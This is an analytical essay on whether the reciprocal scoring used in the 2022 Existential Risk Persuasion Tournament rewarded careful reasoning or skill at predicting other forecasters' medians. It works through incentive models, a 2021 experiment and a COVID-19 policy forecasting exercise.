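# Reciprocal scoring in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: did it reward good arguments or good guesses about other forecasters?

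## The tournament and what its participants were paid for

In a forecasting tournament, people put probabilities on future events, and the organisers score those forecasts once the outcomes are known. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to get good predictions from people, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) between June and October 2022. It covered threats to humanity, chiefly artificial intelligence, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The 169 participants were either experts recruited for their knowledge of a risk area or superforecasters, people with a record of very accurate forecasts on short-run questions in earlier tournaments.

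The central questions ran as far as 2100, and nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the person who made it. So the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for coming close to the median (middle) forecast of a specified group of other participants. There were also separate prizes for good rationales, the written explanations behind the forecasts. What these rewards encouraged participants to do depends on the exact rules, some of which are hard to establish.

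### Why ordinary scoring fails on a question about 2100

Tournaments normally use a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect their best score when they report their true beliefs. A common choice is the Brier score. On a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) describes its use in the large tournament that IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, began in 2011. The first superforecasters came from that tournament, whose organisers moved the top 1% of forecasters into an elite group every year.

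Suppose a forecaster, Dana, puts the chance of some event at 10%. If she reports 10%, her score is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and 0.1² = 0.01 if it doesn't, where lower scores are better. Given her belief, she expects a score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. If she reported 30% instead, she would expect 0.1 × 0.49 + 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.13, which is worse. For any report *r*, her expected score is 0.09 + (*r* − 0.1)², so it worsens with the square of the distance between her report and her belief. The scoring rule is called "proper" because she expects her best score when she reports what she believes.

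The property holds only if pay varies with the score. Witkowski et al. (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, warn that paying only the winner can lead forecasters to take big risks instead of reporting what they believe. Reporting an honest 10% helps a forecaster score well on average, but it is a poor way to beat a hundred rivals, a few of whom will have gambled and got lucky.

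When the event is human extinction by 2100, the most obvious problem is the long wait for the outcome. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview that it is very hard to make people care about a $10 reward for being right about 2100 (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

The rule would fail even if Dana were willing to wait for her money, because she can be paid only if humanity survives. In that case her Brier score is *r*², which is best at *r* = 0, so a forecaster who wants the money should report zero whatever she believes. The rule is therefore no longer proper, and holding the money in escrow or adding interest would not change that.

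Scoring the forecasts in 2101 would also barely distinguish between forecasters if humanity survives. A forecast of 0.38% would receive a score of 0.000014, and a forecast of 3% would receive 0.0009. The scores differ by less than a thousandth of a point on a scale that runs to 1, although the second forecast is about eight times as high. The extinction questions that resolve soon have the same problem. The XPT's median forecasts for AI-caused extinction by 2030 were 0.0001% among superforecasters and 0.02% among AI experts, so both groups will receive nearly perfect scores if no such extinction occurs by then.

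*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-wrote shortly before the tournament, lists slow feedback on accuracy among the reasons ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk. It proposes adding measures of how well forecasters predict one another's judgments. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an outside paper that draws on the XPT's numbers, calls this kind of measure a surrogate endpoint, a term from medicine. A drug trial may track blood pressure because heart attacks take too long to occur, and the XPT tracked predictions of other people's forecasts because it would take too long to find out whether extinction happens. A surrogate is only as good as its link to the outcome it stands in for, and decades of data support that link for blood pressure.

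Some XPT questions had near dates, so forecasts on them can be scored in the ordinary way, against outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports known outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on topics such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. All 38 had resolved by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The next questions resolve in 2030.

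### Who took part, and what they did for four months

The superforecasters were easy to identify because their status rests on a track record, but experts were harder to identify. According to Karger, the institute wrote to people in academic labs, industry and think tanks, asked its professional contacts to pass the invitation on, and received about 500 applications. Research assistants then judged who counted as an expert in each area. The institute wanted the number of experts in each area to match the number of questions in that area, so it took more people from AI than from climate science, and ended up with only about ten on nuclear risk. Karger calls the result a convenience sample of people willing to give four months to the project, and does not claim that it represents experts at large.

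According to the Forecasting Research Institute's working paper, as quoted in a reader's comment on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters reported having attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement long concerned about extinction. Many of the experts therefore came from one intellectual community, and a participant who knew that community had an advantage in predicting their forecasts.

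The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, as does the opening of a post on the AI results that the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar, but both evidently swap the two figures. A table further down the same post records answers from 88 superforecasters on each of the AI risk questions, which would be impossible if there had been only 80.

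Participants worked through four stages. First, each person forecast alone, before seeing anyone else's numbers. Next, the institute put superforecasters in teams with other superforecasters, and experts in teams with experts from all the risk areas, and asked them to discuss and revise their forecasts. Then it merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022.

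All participants had to answer the questions about existential risk. Each also received a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions but could answer more, and some answered all of them. At each stage, participants gave a rationale with their forecasts, and each team summarized its members' main arguments. Karger puts the resulting text at more than five million words.

The tournament took a lot of work, and many participants did not finish. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gives dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. Some who stayed were not very engaged. One participant recalls in the same thread that a single early forecast on pandemics took about 90 minutes, and that teammates often took more than a week to reply, by which time the reasoning was no longer fresh. These are individual recollections, but the gap in dropout rates is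 large enough to matter for a scoring method that compares forecasts with group medians. The experts whose forecasts made up the final median could be a rather different group from those who started.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and counted any fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction. In the table, the all-cause medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, the AI medians from Hadshar, and the last two rows from Karger's interview in Rodriguez and Harris.

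| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural causes such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The expert figures for any cause pool every expert in the tournament, whereas the AI rows use the 29 or 30 AI experts who answered and the nuclear row uses the nuclear experts. (At one point in the interview Karger attaches 6% and 1% to AI extinction. Those are the all-cause figures; elsewhere in the same conversation he gives 3% and 0.38% for AI.)

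After months of reading each other's arguments, the two groups still had median estimates of AI extinction risk that differed by a factor of eight, though they agreed almost exactly about asteroids. Anyone trying to predict both groups' medians needed to know where the groups disagreed and by how much. A participant who correctly predicted both AI medians, 0.38% and 3%, must have entered at least one number that differed from their own estimate of the risk.

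### What earned money and what did not

For short-run questions, the institute used the conventional approach. It put grant money in escrow and promised bonuses in 2024 and 2030 based on how accurate each participant's own forecasts turned out to be under a proper scoring rule, which Karger does not name. These forecasts were the probabilities or quantities that participants gave as their own views.

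For questions about years beyond 2030, the institute paid participants for their reciprocal scores. Each participant gave their own forecast and predicted the median forecasts of two target groups, the superforecasters and the domain experts. Participants whose predictions were closest to the actual medians earned the highest reciprocal scores. The institute paid nothing for participants' own forecasts. Karger calls these the "unincentivised" beliefs and says the institute's report mainly uses them.

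The institute's other accounts of the tournament make it easy to miss that reciprocal scoring directly rewarded predictions of group medians, not participants' own forecasts. Hadshar lists the use of reciprocal scoring to incentivise forecasts on the long-run questions as a distinctive strength of the XPT, and presents the results as the first incentivised public forecasts from superforecasters on existential risk from AI. But the 0.38% and the 3% are medians of participants' own forecasts, so that description doesn't directly apply to them. A superforecaster whose own forecast was 0.38% and one whose own forecast was 38% would have received the same reciprocal payment if they had made the same predictions of the two groups' medians.

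The scoring rule gave participants no incentive to be careful with their own forecasts, but this doesn't show that they were careless. Any care they took came from conscience, the rationale prizes and their teammates, since they had reputations within their teams and had to defend their numbers in writing to people who disagreed. Most earlier estimates of extinction risk came from surveys that asked experts what they thought without paying them for accuracy, and the institute wanted figures comparable with those.

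The rationale prizes are the murkiest part. Hadshar treats them as a separate item, stating that prizes rewarded good rationales and, in a different line, that reciprocal scoring rewarded accuracy on long-run questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement puts it another way. It describes bonus payments for participants who both wrote persuasive rationales and made accurate predictions of other participants. On a literal reading that is a joint condition, so that a brilliant predictor with a dull rationale would get no bonus, and neither would a brilliant writer who misjudged the medians. On a looser reading it just names two things that the institute paid for. Neither text states a threshold or a formula that would decide between them. The looser reading seems likelier, because Hadshar's post is the more detailed of the two on how the tournament worked, but the evidence for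 it is thin. (How judges assessed the rationales is a matter for the case for paying for arguments directly.)

The organisers offered recruits between $2,000 and $10,000 each in total, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours a week over three to four months. Karger doesn't say how much of this depended on the reciprocal score, the rationales or the escrowed bonuses. He also doesn't say whether every participant's pay rose smoothly with the score or only the top scorers won something. Witkowski et al. warn about this difference. If only the top few win a prize, a participant has reason to enter a bold guess about the medians in the hope of landing exactly on one.

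Karger also leaves out how the institute measured the distance between a prediction and a median, and with probabilities this small the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. A participant might predict medians for AI extinction of 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts, when the true medians are 0.38% and 3%. In squared percentage points the errors are about 0.38 and 9, so the miss on the experts counts more than twenty times as heavily. Measured as ratios, the miss on the superforecasters is worse, because the participant overshot their median by a factor of 2.6 and the experts' by a factor of 2. Guessing zero for every superforecaster median on extinction would score almost perfectly under the squared measure and very badly under a ratio or logarithmic one. Squared errors would mostly reward knowing roughly how worried the experts are, while ratios would reward being able to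 tell a one-in-a-thousand view from a one-in-a-hundred view.

The timing of the predictions matters for a similar reason. Karger describes participants as predicting the median of a group whose forecasts they could not see. That description fits the first stage, when everyone worked alone, better than the later ones. By the third stage, superforecasters and experts sat on the same teams, and in the fourth they looked at other teams' forecasts. If participants could revise their predictions of the medians during these later stages, part of the exercise was remembering what colleagues had said. The published descriptions by Karger and by Hadshar do not specify the stage at which participants made these predictions, or which stage's medians the institute compared them with.

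This may not affect the medians much, since the institute reports that few participants changed their minds. The composition of the expert group could affect them more, since half the experts dropped out.

### One number in 2021, two kinds of number in 2022

Reciprocal scoring was about a year old when the XPT began, and its original form differed from the one the tournament used. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed dividing accurate forecasters into independent groups and asking each person to predict the other group's median. In this design, each forecaster gives one number per question, which serves as both their own answer and their prediction of the other group's median, and their private belief is not recorded.

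They suggested a prize inversely proportional to the squared distance between a person's forecast and the other team's median. Taken literally, this would give an infinite prize for an exact match, so any working version needs a cap. In practice they used a simpler payment, in an online experiment in June 2021. They asked members of the public about ten quantities that would be known by the end of that month, such as COVID-19 case counts, temperatures and oil prices. They told 428 of these people that the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters would each get $100. Everyone also received a flat $5.

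In a further exercise, on COVID-19 policy, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimated American deaths with and without measures such as mask mandates. No one can ever observe how many people would have died under a policy that governments did not adopt, so those estimates can never be checked, whereas a forecast about 2100 can be checked eventually.

The 2021 design pays forecasters for the same number it uses in the published estimate. If Dana believes 10% and expects the panel's median to be 0.38%, the rule pays her to write 0.38%, and that number goes into the estimate. In theory the estimate should still be good, but this depends on the quality of the panel. The XPT asked for the two numbers separately, so Dana could write 10% as her own forecast and 0.38% as her prediction of the superforecasters, and readers would learn both. The drawback is that the institute mainly published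 participants' own forecasts, which it had not paid for.

The target also changed in two ways. In the June 2021 experiment, members of the public predicted the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters who were themselves competing for money under Brier scores, on questions that resolved within weeks. On the XPT's long-run questions, the target was a median of forecasts that carried no payment for accuracy. The 2021 forecasters also predicted a separate panel, whereas the XPT asked superforecasters and experts to predict their own group as well as the other, so half of each participant's task was to predict his or her own group.

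Suppose Dana's own XPT forecast for AI-caused extinction by 2100 is 10%, and she predicts 0.38% for the superforecasters and 3% for the experts. Both predictions are exactly right, so her error is zero under any sensible measure of distance, and her reciprocal score on the question is perfect. The calculation doesn't use her own forecast or her rationale. Her score would be the same if she had forecast 0.01% or 60%, and whether her rationale was a careful argument, a paraphrase of a teammate's or blank.

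A second participant, Eli, has spent weeks on the arguments and settled on 0.38%, which we will assume is correct. He finds his reasons so convincing that he expects most experts to share them, and he predicts medians of 0.38% for the superforecasters and 0.5% for the experts. He misses the expert median by two and a half percentage points and scores worse than Dana, although her own forecast was 26 times the correct figure.

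Under the 2021 rules, with superforecasters as the panel, both of them would have entered 0.38% and tied, and the organisers would never have learned that they disagreed. The XPT records the disagreement, but Dana scores higher. Whether she would also have earned more money depends on whether the bonus required a persuasive rationale as well, which the institute's announcement leaves unclear. If it did, and Dana wrote nothing, she would have received no bonus despite a perfect reciprocal score.

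## The case that predicting other forecasters rewards careful reasoning

Dana beat Eli because she knew what the two groups thought and he did not. Defenders of reciprocal scoring would answer that few forecasters are in her position. Participants who cannot see the target group's forecasts have to estimate its median. If they know that its members are careful and have good records, their best guide is the evidence those members will study, so they have to study it too. Similarly, the best way to guess the total that ten good accountants will get for a long column of figures is to add up the column.

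Karger and colleagues built their 2021 paper on this argument. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a blog post from the following month, restates it using the idea of a Schelling point, an answer that people who cannot communicate choose because each expects the others to choose it. If forecasters all expect each other to aim for accuracy, the accurate answer is the natural one to choose. The post adds that the same reasoning can make forecasts worse, because good forecasters who expect weak colleagues to give a weak answer will give that answer too.

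The argument depends on whose forecasts people have to predict. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that someone predicting a random New Yorker's forecast on a very complex topic might do best to answer 50%, because the New Yorker would probably say that. He thinks the incentive is better when people have to predict the forecasts of a group of accurate forecasters or experts.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* adds that predicting other forecasters allows fast feedback. Even on a question about 2100, forecasters can find out within days how well they predicted each other, so they can learn from their mistakes and expect to be held to account. Tetlock and his co-authors therefore expected the accuracy of these predictions to decline more slowly than that of ordinary forecasts as questions reached further into the future. They drew this as a projected curve and had no data for it. They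 also proposed "shadowing", which pairs each long-run question with a prediction of other people's answers, and the XPT adopted much the same arrangement.

### Anna, Bob and Charlie

Karger and colleagues explain the incentive with a small game. Anna, Bob and Charlie must each predict how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They can write 0 with no work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they cannot see each other's answers. If all three match, each wins a large prize; otherwise, nobody wins anything. The modelled answer is the most likely to be right, but the organiser doesn't know that, because the death toll is what the organiser wants to learn.

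An equilibrium is a set of answers from which no player can earn a larger prize by changing only their own answer. The players can win the prize in three equilibria: everyone writes 0, everyone writes 100 million, or everyone writes 500 million. If the other two write 0, Bob gains nothing from doing the modelling, because his better answer wouldn't match theirs and all three would lose the prize. The payoffs alone give the players no reason to prefer careful work.

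To rule out the lazy equilibria, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always does the serious modelling and that the prize is large enough to keep her doing it. Bob and Charlie know that at least one player is like this, but need not know who. Everyone also believes that players who do the modelling will reach the same answer. Nobody can then win by answering 0 or 100 million, because Anna will never give either answer. Bob and Charlie can win only by answering 500 million, so they do the modelling too. Karger and colleagues add that the result would hold with a million players.

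This argument makes a strong assumption that forecasters who work hard will reach the same answer. If serious modelling could lead one person to 300 million and another to 700 million, Bob could do all the work and still fail to predict the others' answers. After four months of work, the XPT's superforecasters and AI experts still gave very different probabilities of AI-caused extinction.

The game also has an equilibrium in which Bob and Charlie give lazy answers. Suppose Anna writes 500 million while Bob and Charlie both write 0. Bob cannot win by changing his answer, because Charlie's 0 still prevents a match, and the same is true for Charlie. Neither can earn a larger prize alone, so this meets the paper's definition of an equilibrium. Anna's presence guarantees only that the others can never win with a lazy answer. They still have to trust each other to do the work, and if the modelling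 is tedious and they doubt each other, both may reasonably give up on the prize.

A single Anna has even less influence under the rule that Karger and colleagues recommend for real tournaments, which rewards each forecaster for closeness to the other team's median. If two teams of 25 each have one hard worker who writes 500 million and 24 people who write 0, both medians are 0. The lazy forecasters score perfectly, and the two hard workers miss by 500 million. For a median rule to reward careful work, forecasters must expect more than half of the other team to do it. They can plausibly expect that of superforecasters, which is a good reason to recruit them, but this is a much stronger condition than having one good-faith player.

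The XPT avoided part of this problem because its target medians came from participants' own forecasts, which were unpaid. The target group therefore had no financial reason to coordinate on a number that took little thought, but it also had little financial reason to work hard.

### Why the best forecast can be an honest one

In the game, people who work hard all find the same number. Real forecasters find different numbers, so Karger and colleagues also offer a model with noise. Each forecaster chooses an amount of effort *e* and receives a signal θᵢ, which is her private estimate of the true value θ. The signal comes from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1/*e*, so twice the effort halves the variance. She then submits a forecast *f*, and her utility is

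*U* = −α(*f* − θ)² − π(*f* − *f̄*)² − *C*(*e*)

Here α measures how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, π is the size of the prize for being close to other people, *f̄* is the average of everyone's forecasts, and *C*(*e*) is the cost of her effort. (In practice Karger and colleagues use the median, so that a few wild answers cannot move the target.)

By the time she picks *f*, she has already spent the effort, so *C*(*e*) no longer affects her choice. She knows neither θ nor *f̄* and has to use what she expects them to be, given her signal. Setting the derivative of her expected utility with respect to *f* to zero gives

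α(*f* − E[θ | θᵢ]) + π(*f* − E[*f̄* | θᵢ]) = 0

and solving for *f* gives

*f* = (α / (α + π)) · E[θ | θᵢ] + (π / (α + π)) · E[*f̄* | θᵢ]

Her best forecast is a weighted average of what she thinks is true and what she thinks the others will say. The 2021 text leaves out the division by α + π, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* restores. The division is needed to make the weights add up to one. Without it, if α is 1, π is 3 and she expects both the truth and the average forecast to be 500 million, the formula gives 2 billion as her best forecast.

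With the division, she writes 500 million whatever the size of the prize. If she expected the others to average only 100 million, she would write (500 + 3 × 100) / 4 = 200 million, three quarters of the way towards a number she thinks is wrong. The method therefore rewards an honest answer only if she expects the others' average to match her own estimate.

In this model, each forecaster's only information is her own signal, θᵢ. Before receiving it, she considers every value of θ equally likely, so her best estimate of the truth is θᵢ. Suppose everyone else reports their own signal. Their errors are independent and there are very many of them, so the errors cancel and the average report equals θ. Her best estimate of that average is therefore also θᵢ. Both terms in the weighted average equal θᵢ, so she reports her signal too.

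Ui (2014), in *The Social Value of Public Information with Convex Costs of Information Acquisition*, analyzes a game of the same family and states that its equilibrium is unique. Each player combines a private signal with the estimate that public information supports, and puts no weight on that estimate when public information has no precision. Honest reporting is then the only outcome, but this depends on players having no public information, and real forecasters share a good deal of it.

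The 2021 model by Karger and colleagues also simplifies the framework it is based on, from Myatt and Wallace's *Endogenous Information Acquisition in Coordination Games* (2012). In that framework, players choose how much effort to put into reading each of several signals, and they attend to the clearest ones, even if those are inaccurate. Forecasters in the 2021 model have one private signal each, so they never face that choice.

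The prize improves forecasts by increasing effort. When everyone reports honestly, the average equals the truth, so a forecaster's expected squared distance from either is 1/*e*. She chooses her effort *e* to minimise (α + π)/*e* + *C*(*e*). If *C*(*e*) = *e*, the best choice is the square root of α + π. With α = 1 and no prize, she chooses an effort of 1. A prize of π = 3 raises it to 2 and halves the variance of her signal. The organiser therefore gets a better estimate of θ without being able to observe it.

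The same calculation gives the best available defence of the XPT's rules. Under those rules, α applies only to a participant's own forecast and π only to her predictions of other people's. But if one signal informs both, her total loss is still (α + π)/*e* and she puts in the same effort as before, so paying her to predict others also improves her own unpaid forecast. For AI risk, the defence cannot hold with both target groups. Their medians of 0.38% and 3% cannot both be right, so at least one group's signals must have centred on something other than the truth.

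### Four ways to cheat the method

Karger and colleagues concede that their method is not "knave-proof", and they discuss four ways in which forecasters might depart from honest, careful answers.

Forecasters may expect their peers to be biased. Someone who thinks the others are too optimistic about pandemics will move her forecast towards theirs. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* gives the example of a forecaster who decides that China hawks are obsessed with biological war and copies their view instead of studying the risk. The remedy is to use target groups with strong records, so that nobody has grounds to expect a bias. Superforecasters had been well calibrated on a wide range of short-run questions, meaning that events they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. But the Forecasting Research Institute later found that the XPT's superforecasters had given an average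 probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems went on to achieve on four benchmarks. A participant who suspected a similar bias in the superforecasters' long-run forecasts would have earned a better reciprocal score by copying it than by correcting it.

Private information creates a different problem. Suppose a forecaster has read an important article in a language that few people know. The article changes her mind, but if she thinks the other team has missed it, she does better to forecast as if she hadn't read it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so she should use it.

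That figure is sensitive to the assumptions. With 12 people on the other team, roughly the size Karger and colleagues used in their COVID-19 exercise, the chance that everyone misses the article is 0.9¹², or 28%. Teammates' chances of finding it are also unlikely to be independent, because if one of them can't read Finnish, the others probably can't either. Whoever finds the article must still persuade enough teammates to move the median.

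Forecasters may also be lazy. To counter this, Karger and colleagues propose recruiting people who value their reputation for rigour and requiring them to contribute visibly to their team's discussions. They also propose a competition within each team for the best rationales, which outside judges would mark for creativity, logical rigour and empirical accuracy. Although they invented reciprocal scoring, they did not rely on the score alone to produce good arguments.

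Two friends on opposite teams could also agree on a number and skip the analysis. The proposed defences are keeping team membership anonymous, monitoring how people reason, and either using more than two teams or scoring forecasters against randomly chosen individuals. According to Astral Codex Ten, these probably wouldn't stop a dedicated cheat, but people can cheat in any tournament and most tournaments still work. The XPT merged its teams in the third stage, so its groups were no longer separate.

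### An experiment with 1,284 people

The online experiment of June 2021 tested whether people who predict superforecasters' forecasts are as accurate as people who try to predict the outcomes themselves. Karger and colleagues registered their plan in advance. They excluded 195 of the 1,479 people who completed the survey, mostly for failing attention checks, rushing or giving impossible answers, leaving 1,284. Participants gave five percentiles for each of the ten questions, which concerned a date a little under four weeks away. The 50th percentile, for example, is the number the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to be above or below.

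The experimenters assigned participants at random to one of three groups. The 428 people in the reciprocal group competed for $100 prizes by trying to match the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. Another 423 people competed for the same prizes by trying to come closest to the actual outcomes. The 433 people in the control group had no accuracy score, and five of them would win $100 each by lottery.

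Karger and colleagues measured accuracy as the squared distance between each person's 50th-percentile forecast and the true value. They put the ten questions on a common scale by subtracting the control group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Lower scores are better. The control group's mean is therefore 0, but its median is −0.34 because a few very inaccurate forecasts pull the mean up. The table gives the medians they reported for each group.

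| Group | Error of central forecast | Error across all five percentiles | Minutes on survey | Sources per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37.1 | 1.00 |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41.5 | 1.50 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 43.8 | 1.35 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 134.5 | 2.00 |

On the main measure, people who predicted superforecasters' forecasts did almost exactly as well as those who predicted outcomes, and better than the control group (p = 0.001). This is the best evidence for the method. An earlier test of a similar mechanism, by Court and colleagues on box-office revenues, had no control group. A smaller trial that Karger and colleagues ran almost a year before this study, with different questions and forecasters, also found no significant difference between the two scoring methods.

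The experiment did not detect a difference between −0.52 and −0.53 (p = 0.40), but this does not prove that the two methods are equally good. The group means were −0.12 and −0.18, and given the spread of the scores, a 95% interval for the gap between them runs from about −0.07 to 0.19. At the upper end, reciprocal scoring would lose all of the average improvement that ordinary scoring achieved over the control group. The close match between the medians makes this unlikely, but ruling it out would take a larger experiment.

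Reciprocal scoring did somewhat worse on the second measure, which adds up the squared distances of all five percentiles from the truth. The gap between −0.51 and −0.61 is statistically significant (p = 0.03). But this measure penalizes forecasters for expressing uncertainty. In an example from the paper, a forecaster gives percentiles of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees for a temperature that turns out to be 75, and her squared errors add up to 1,125. If she had entered about 80 for all five, they would have added up to about 125.

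People who predicted superforecasters' forecasts expressed more uncertainty than the outcome-scored group. Based on the group medians, their range from the lowest percentile to the highest was wider on eight of the ten questions and equal on the other two. Some of the gap on the second measure may therefore reflect wider ranges rather than worse judgment.

Nobody graded how carefully people reasoned, but Karger and colleagues recorded how long they spent and how many sources they used. Neither measure differed significantly between the two accuracy-scored groups. The differences from the control group were small in absolute terms. The median time was 43.8 minutes against 37.1, or about 40 extra seconds per question. The result is consistent with people thinking a little harder, but they could also have got closer to the truth by following the link to past data that came with every question.

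The experimenters also told the reciprocal group that superforecasters are known to be very accurate, so the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. They thus gave participants the conclusion of the theoretical argument before testing whether they would act on it, and implied that guessing superforecasters' habits was the wrong strategy. They told the control group to answer as they would among friends, and that nobody would come back to them about their accuracy. The control group's worse scores may be due partly to these casual instructions and not only to the lack of a prize.

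Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the results were some evidence that predicting another group can improve accuracy, and that he wanted to do much more research. That seems about right, since the experiment supports the method for questions that can be checked within a few weeks, with a trusted target group and explicit advice to aim for the truth.

### Thirteen policies and two teams

Karger and colleagues ran their second study, the COVID-19 exercise, in the summer of 2020. The two teams estimated that year's American death toll, first as things stood and then under each of 13 policies, assuming the government imposed it immediately. Eleven policies were single measures, such as closing schools or banning gatherings of more than ten people, and two combined several measures. A policy's estimated effect was the difference between the death toll forecast under that policy and the one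 forecast as things stood. Each forecaster's bonus depended on the average squared distance between their forecasts and the other team's medians, so pay varied smoothly with the score.

The teams' two weeks of effort looks much more like careful work than 40 extra seconds does. Members forecast alone for the first four days. After that they could use message boards and see their own team's median, but they had no contact with the other team. They read epidemiological models, clinical papers and news reports, made their own calculations, and submitted an average of about four forecasts per question.

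The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between their estimated effects for 2020 (1 means identical orders and 0 means no relationship). A little of this agreement follows from logic, since a bundle should save at least as many lives as any measure in it, and a ban on gatherings of more than ten people covers everything that a ban on more than 50 does. But such cases make up only 7 of the 78 pairs of policies. The correlation was lower for the teams' 25th percentile estimates, at 0.60, and for their 75th percentile estimates, at 0.74.

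The estimates are also consistent with one another. Forecasters thought that combining a mask mandate, mask distribution and a three-week stay-at-home order would save about 48,000 lives in 2020. Their separate estimates for the three measures add up to almost 65,000. The combined effect should be smaller than the sum, because masks prevent fewer deaths when people stay at home.

None of this shows that the estimates were right. The rule rewards forecasters for agreeing, so we would expect them to agree whether or not they found the truth. Suppose, in the formal model, that everybody's signal is too low by the same amount *b*, and nobody knows it. Each forecaster still does best to report her signal. The teams' medians still match, reciprocal scores are excellent, and every additional forecaster brings the average closer to θ − *b*. Larger teams and bigger prizes reduce noise, but they don't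 correct a shared mistake. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* also notes that teams may converge because they hold the same misconceptions.

The baseline forecasts could later be checked against actual deaths, and they were much too low. The forecasters' combined median for 2020 was 280,000 American COVID-19 deaths (an appendix gives 285,000). The actual number was just under 379,000, and the shortfall of about 99,000 was roughly twice the number of lives they expected the best bundle of policies to save. For 2021 the median forecast was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September, already more than the 300,000 deaths that the typical forecaster had given only a 5% chance of exceeding. The forecasts were made in early August 2020, and Karger and colleagues point out that other projections were similar as late as September. Careful people working from the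 best available evidence could easily have been this far out, and agreement with the other team would not have revealed the error.

Forecasters can rank policies correctly even if their baseline is wrong, and Karger and colleagues compare the ranking with later research. Sharma and colleagues studied 114 areas of Europe and found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures. This is consistent with the forecasters' ranking, which put a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second from bottom. But the forecasters considered the stay-at-home order the most effective single measure, and several later analyses found only weak evidence that such orders work. Karger and colleagues suggest that their hypothetical order was stricter than most real ones.

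Astral Codex Ten made a similar comparison with a well-known study of pandemic policies by Brauner and colleagues, and reported that the order looked roughly right. The post added that a perfect match would not have been very impressive, because a forecaster could have found the same study, judged it the best available, and repeated its results. Judging which study to trust is a skill that is useful to policymakers, but it is a smaller achievement than working out the answer.

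Karger and colleagues also asked the forecasters, in an anonymous survey, whether they had been honest. Of the 19 who completed it, 12 said they had always reported their exact true beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, and put the average difference at 15%. Four respondents had suspected the other group of bias, and three thought they might have information the other group lacked. These are two of the dangers the paper anticipates.

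The most common reason, which seven people gave, was that they had treated their own team's median as a good proxy for the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. The paper does not list this among its four dangers. The platform displayed their team's median after the first four days, so anyone could use it without doing further research. Having large teams share everything is the remedy for private information, but it also makes this shortcut more reliable, because two teams that have each found all the evidence will have nearly the same median.

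## The case that it rewards reading other people's minds

Critics of reciprocal scoring would expect forecasters to take shortcuts such as copying their own team's median. People who are paid to match a group have a reason to study the group, but they have a reason to study the question only if they think the group has studied it too.

The economist John Maynard Keynes described the problem in 1936, when he compared the stock market to a newspaper competition. Readers had to pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to the reader whose choices came closest to the average choices of all the entrants. A reader's own taste would not help her win, and knowing the other readers' tastes would help little, because they were also choosing to win rather than by taste. Karger and colleagues list this contest among the precedents for their method.

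Unlike a ranking of faces, a pandemic death toll has a correct value that forecasters can agree on. How close their answers come to that value depends on what they know about each other's knowledge.

### Paying two people to agree

In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, Waggoner and Chen (2014) studied games in which two people answer the same question separately and earn more the closer their answers are. In the ESP game, for example, two players see the same picture and score points when they both type the same word. A player who recognises a woodcock may still type "bird", because her partner may not know the species.

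Waggoner and Chen prove that these games always have an equilibrium in which both players answer from common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without limit. The equilibrium is strict, meaning that a player who departs from it alone earns less. The player who typed "bird" therefore had good reason to, because "woodcock" would probably have earned her fewer points.

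In one of their examples, both players know the right answer and both give the wrong one. The right answer to a yes-or-no question depends on whether the world is in state A (40% likely), B (35%) or C (25%). It is no in A and yes in B and C. The first player can tell only whether the state is A, and the second can tell only whether it is C. They win a prize if their answers match.

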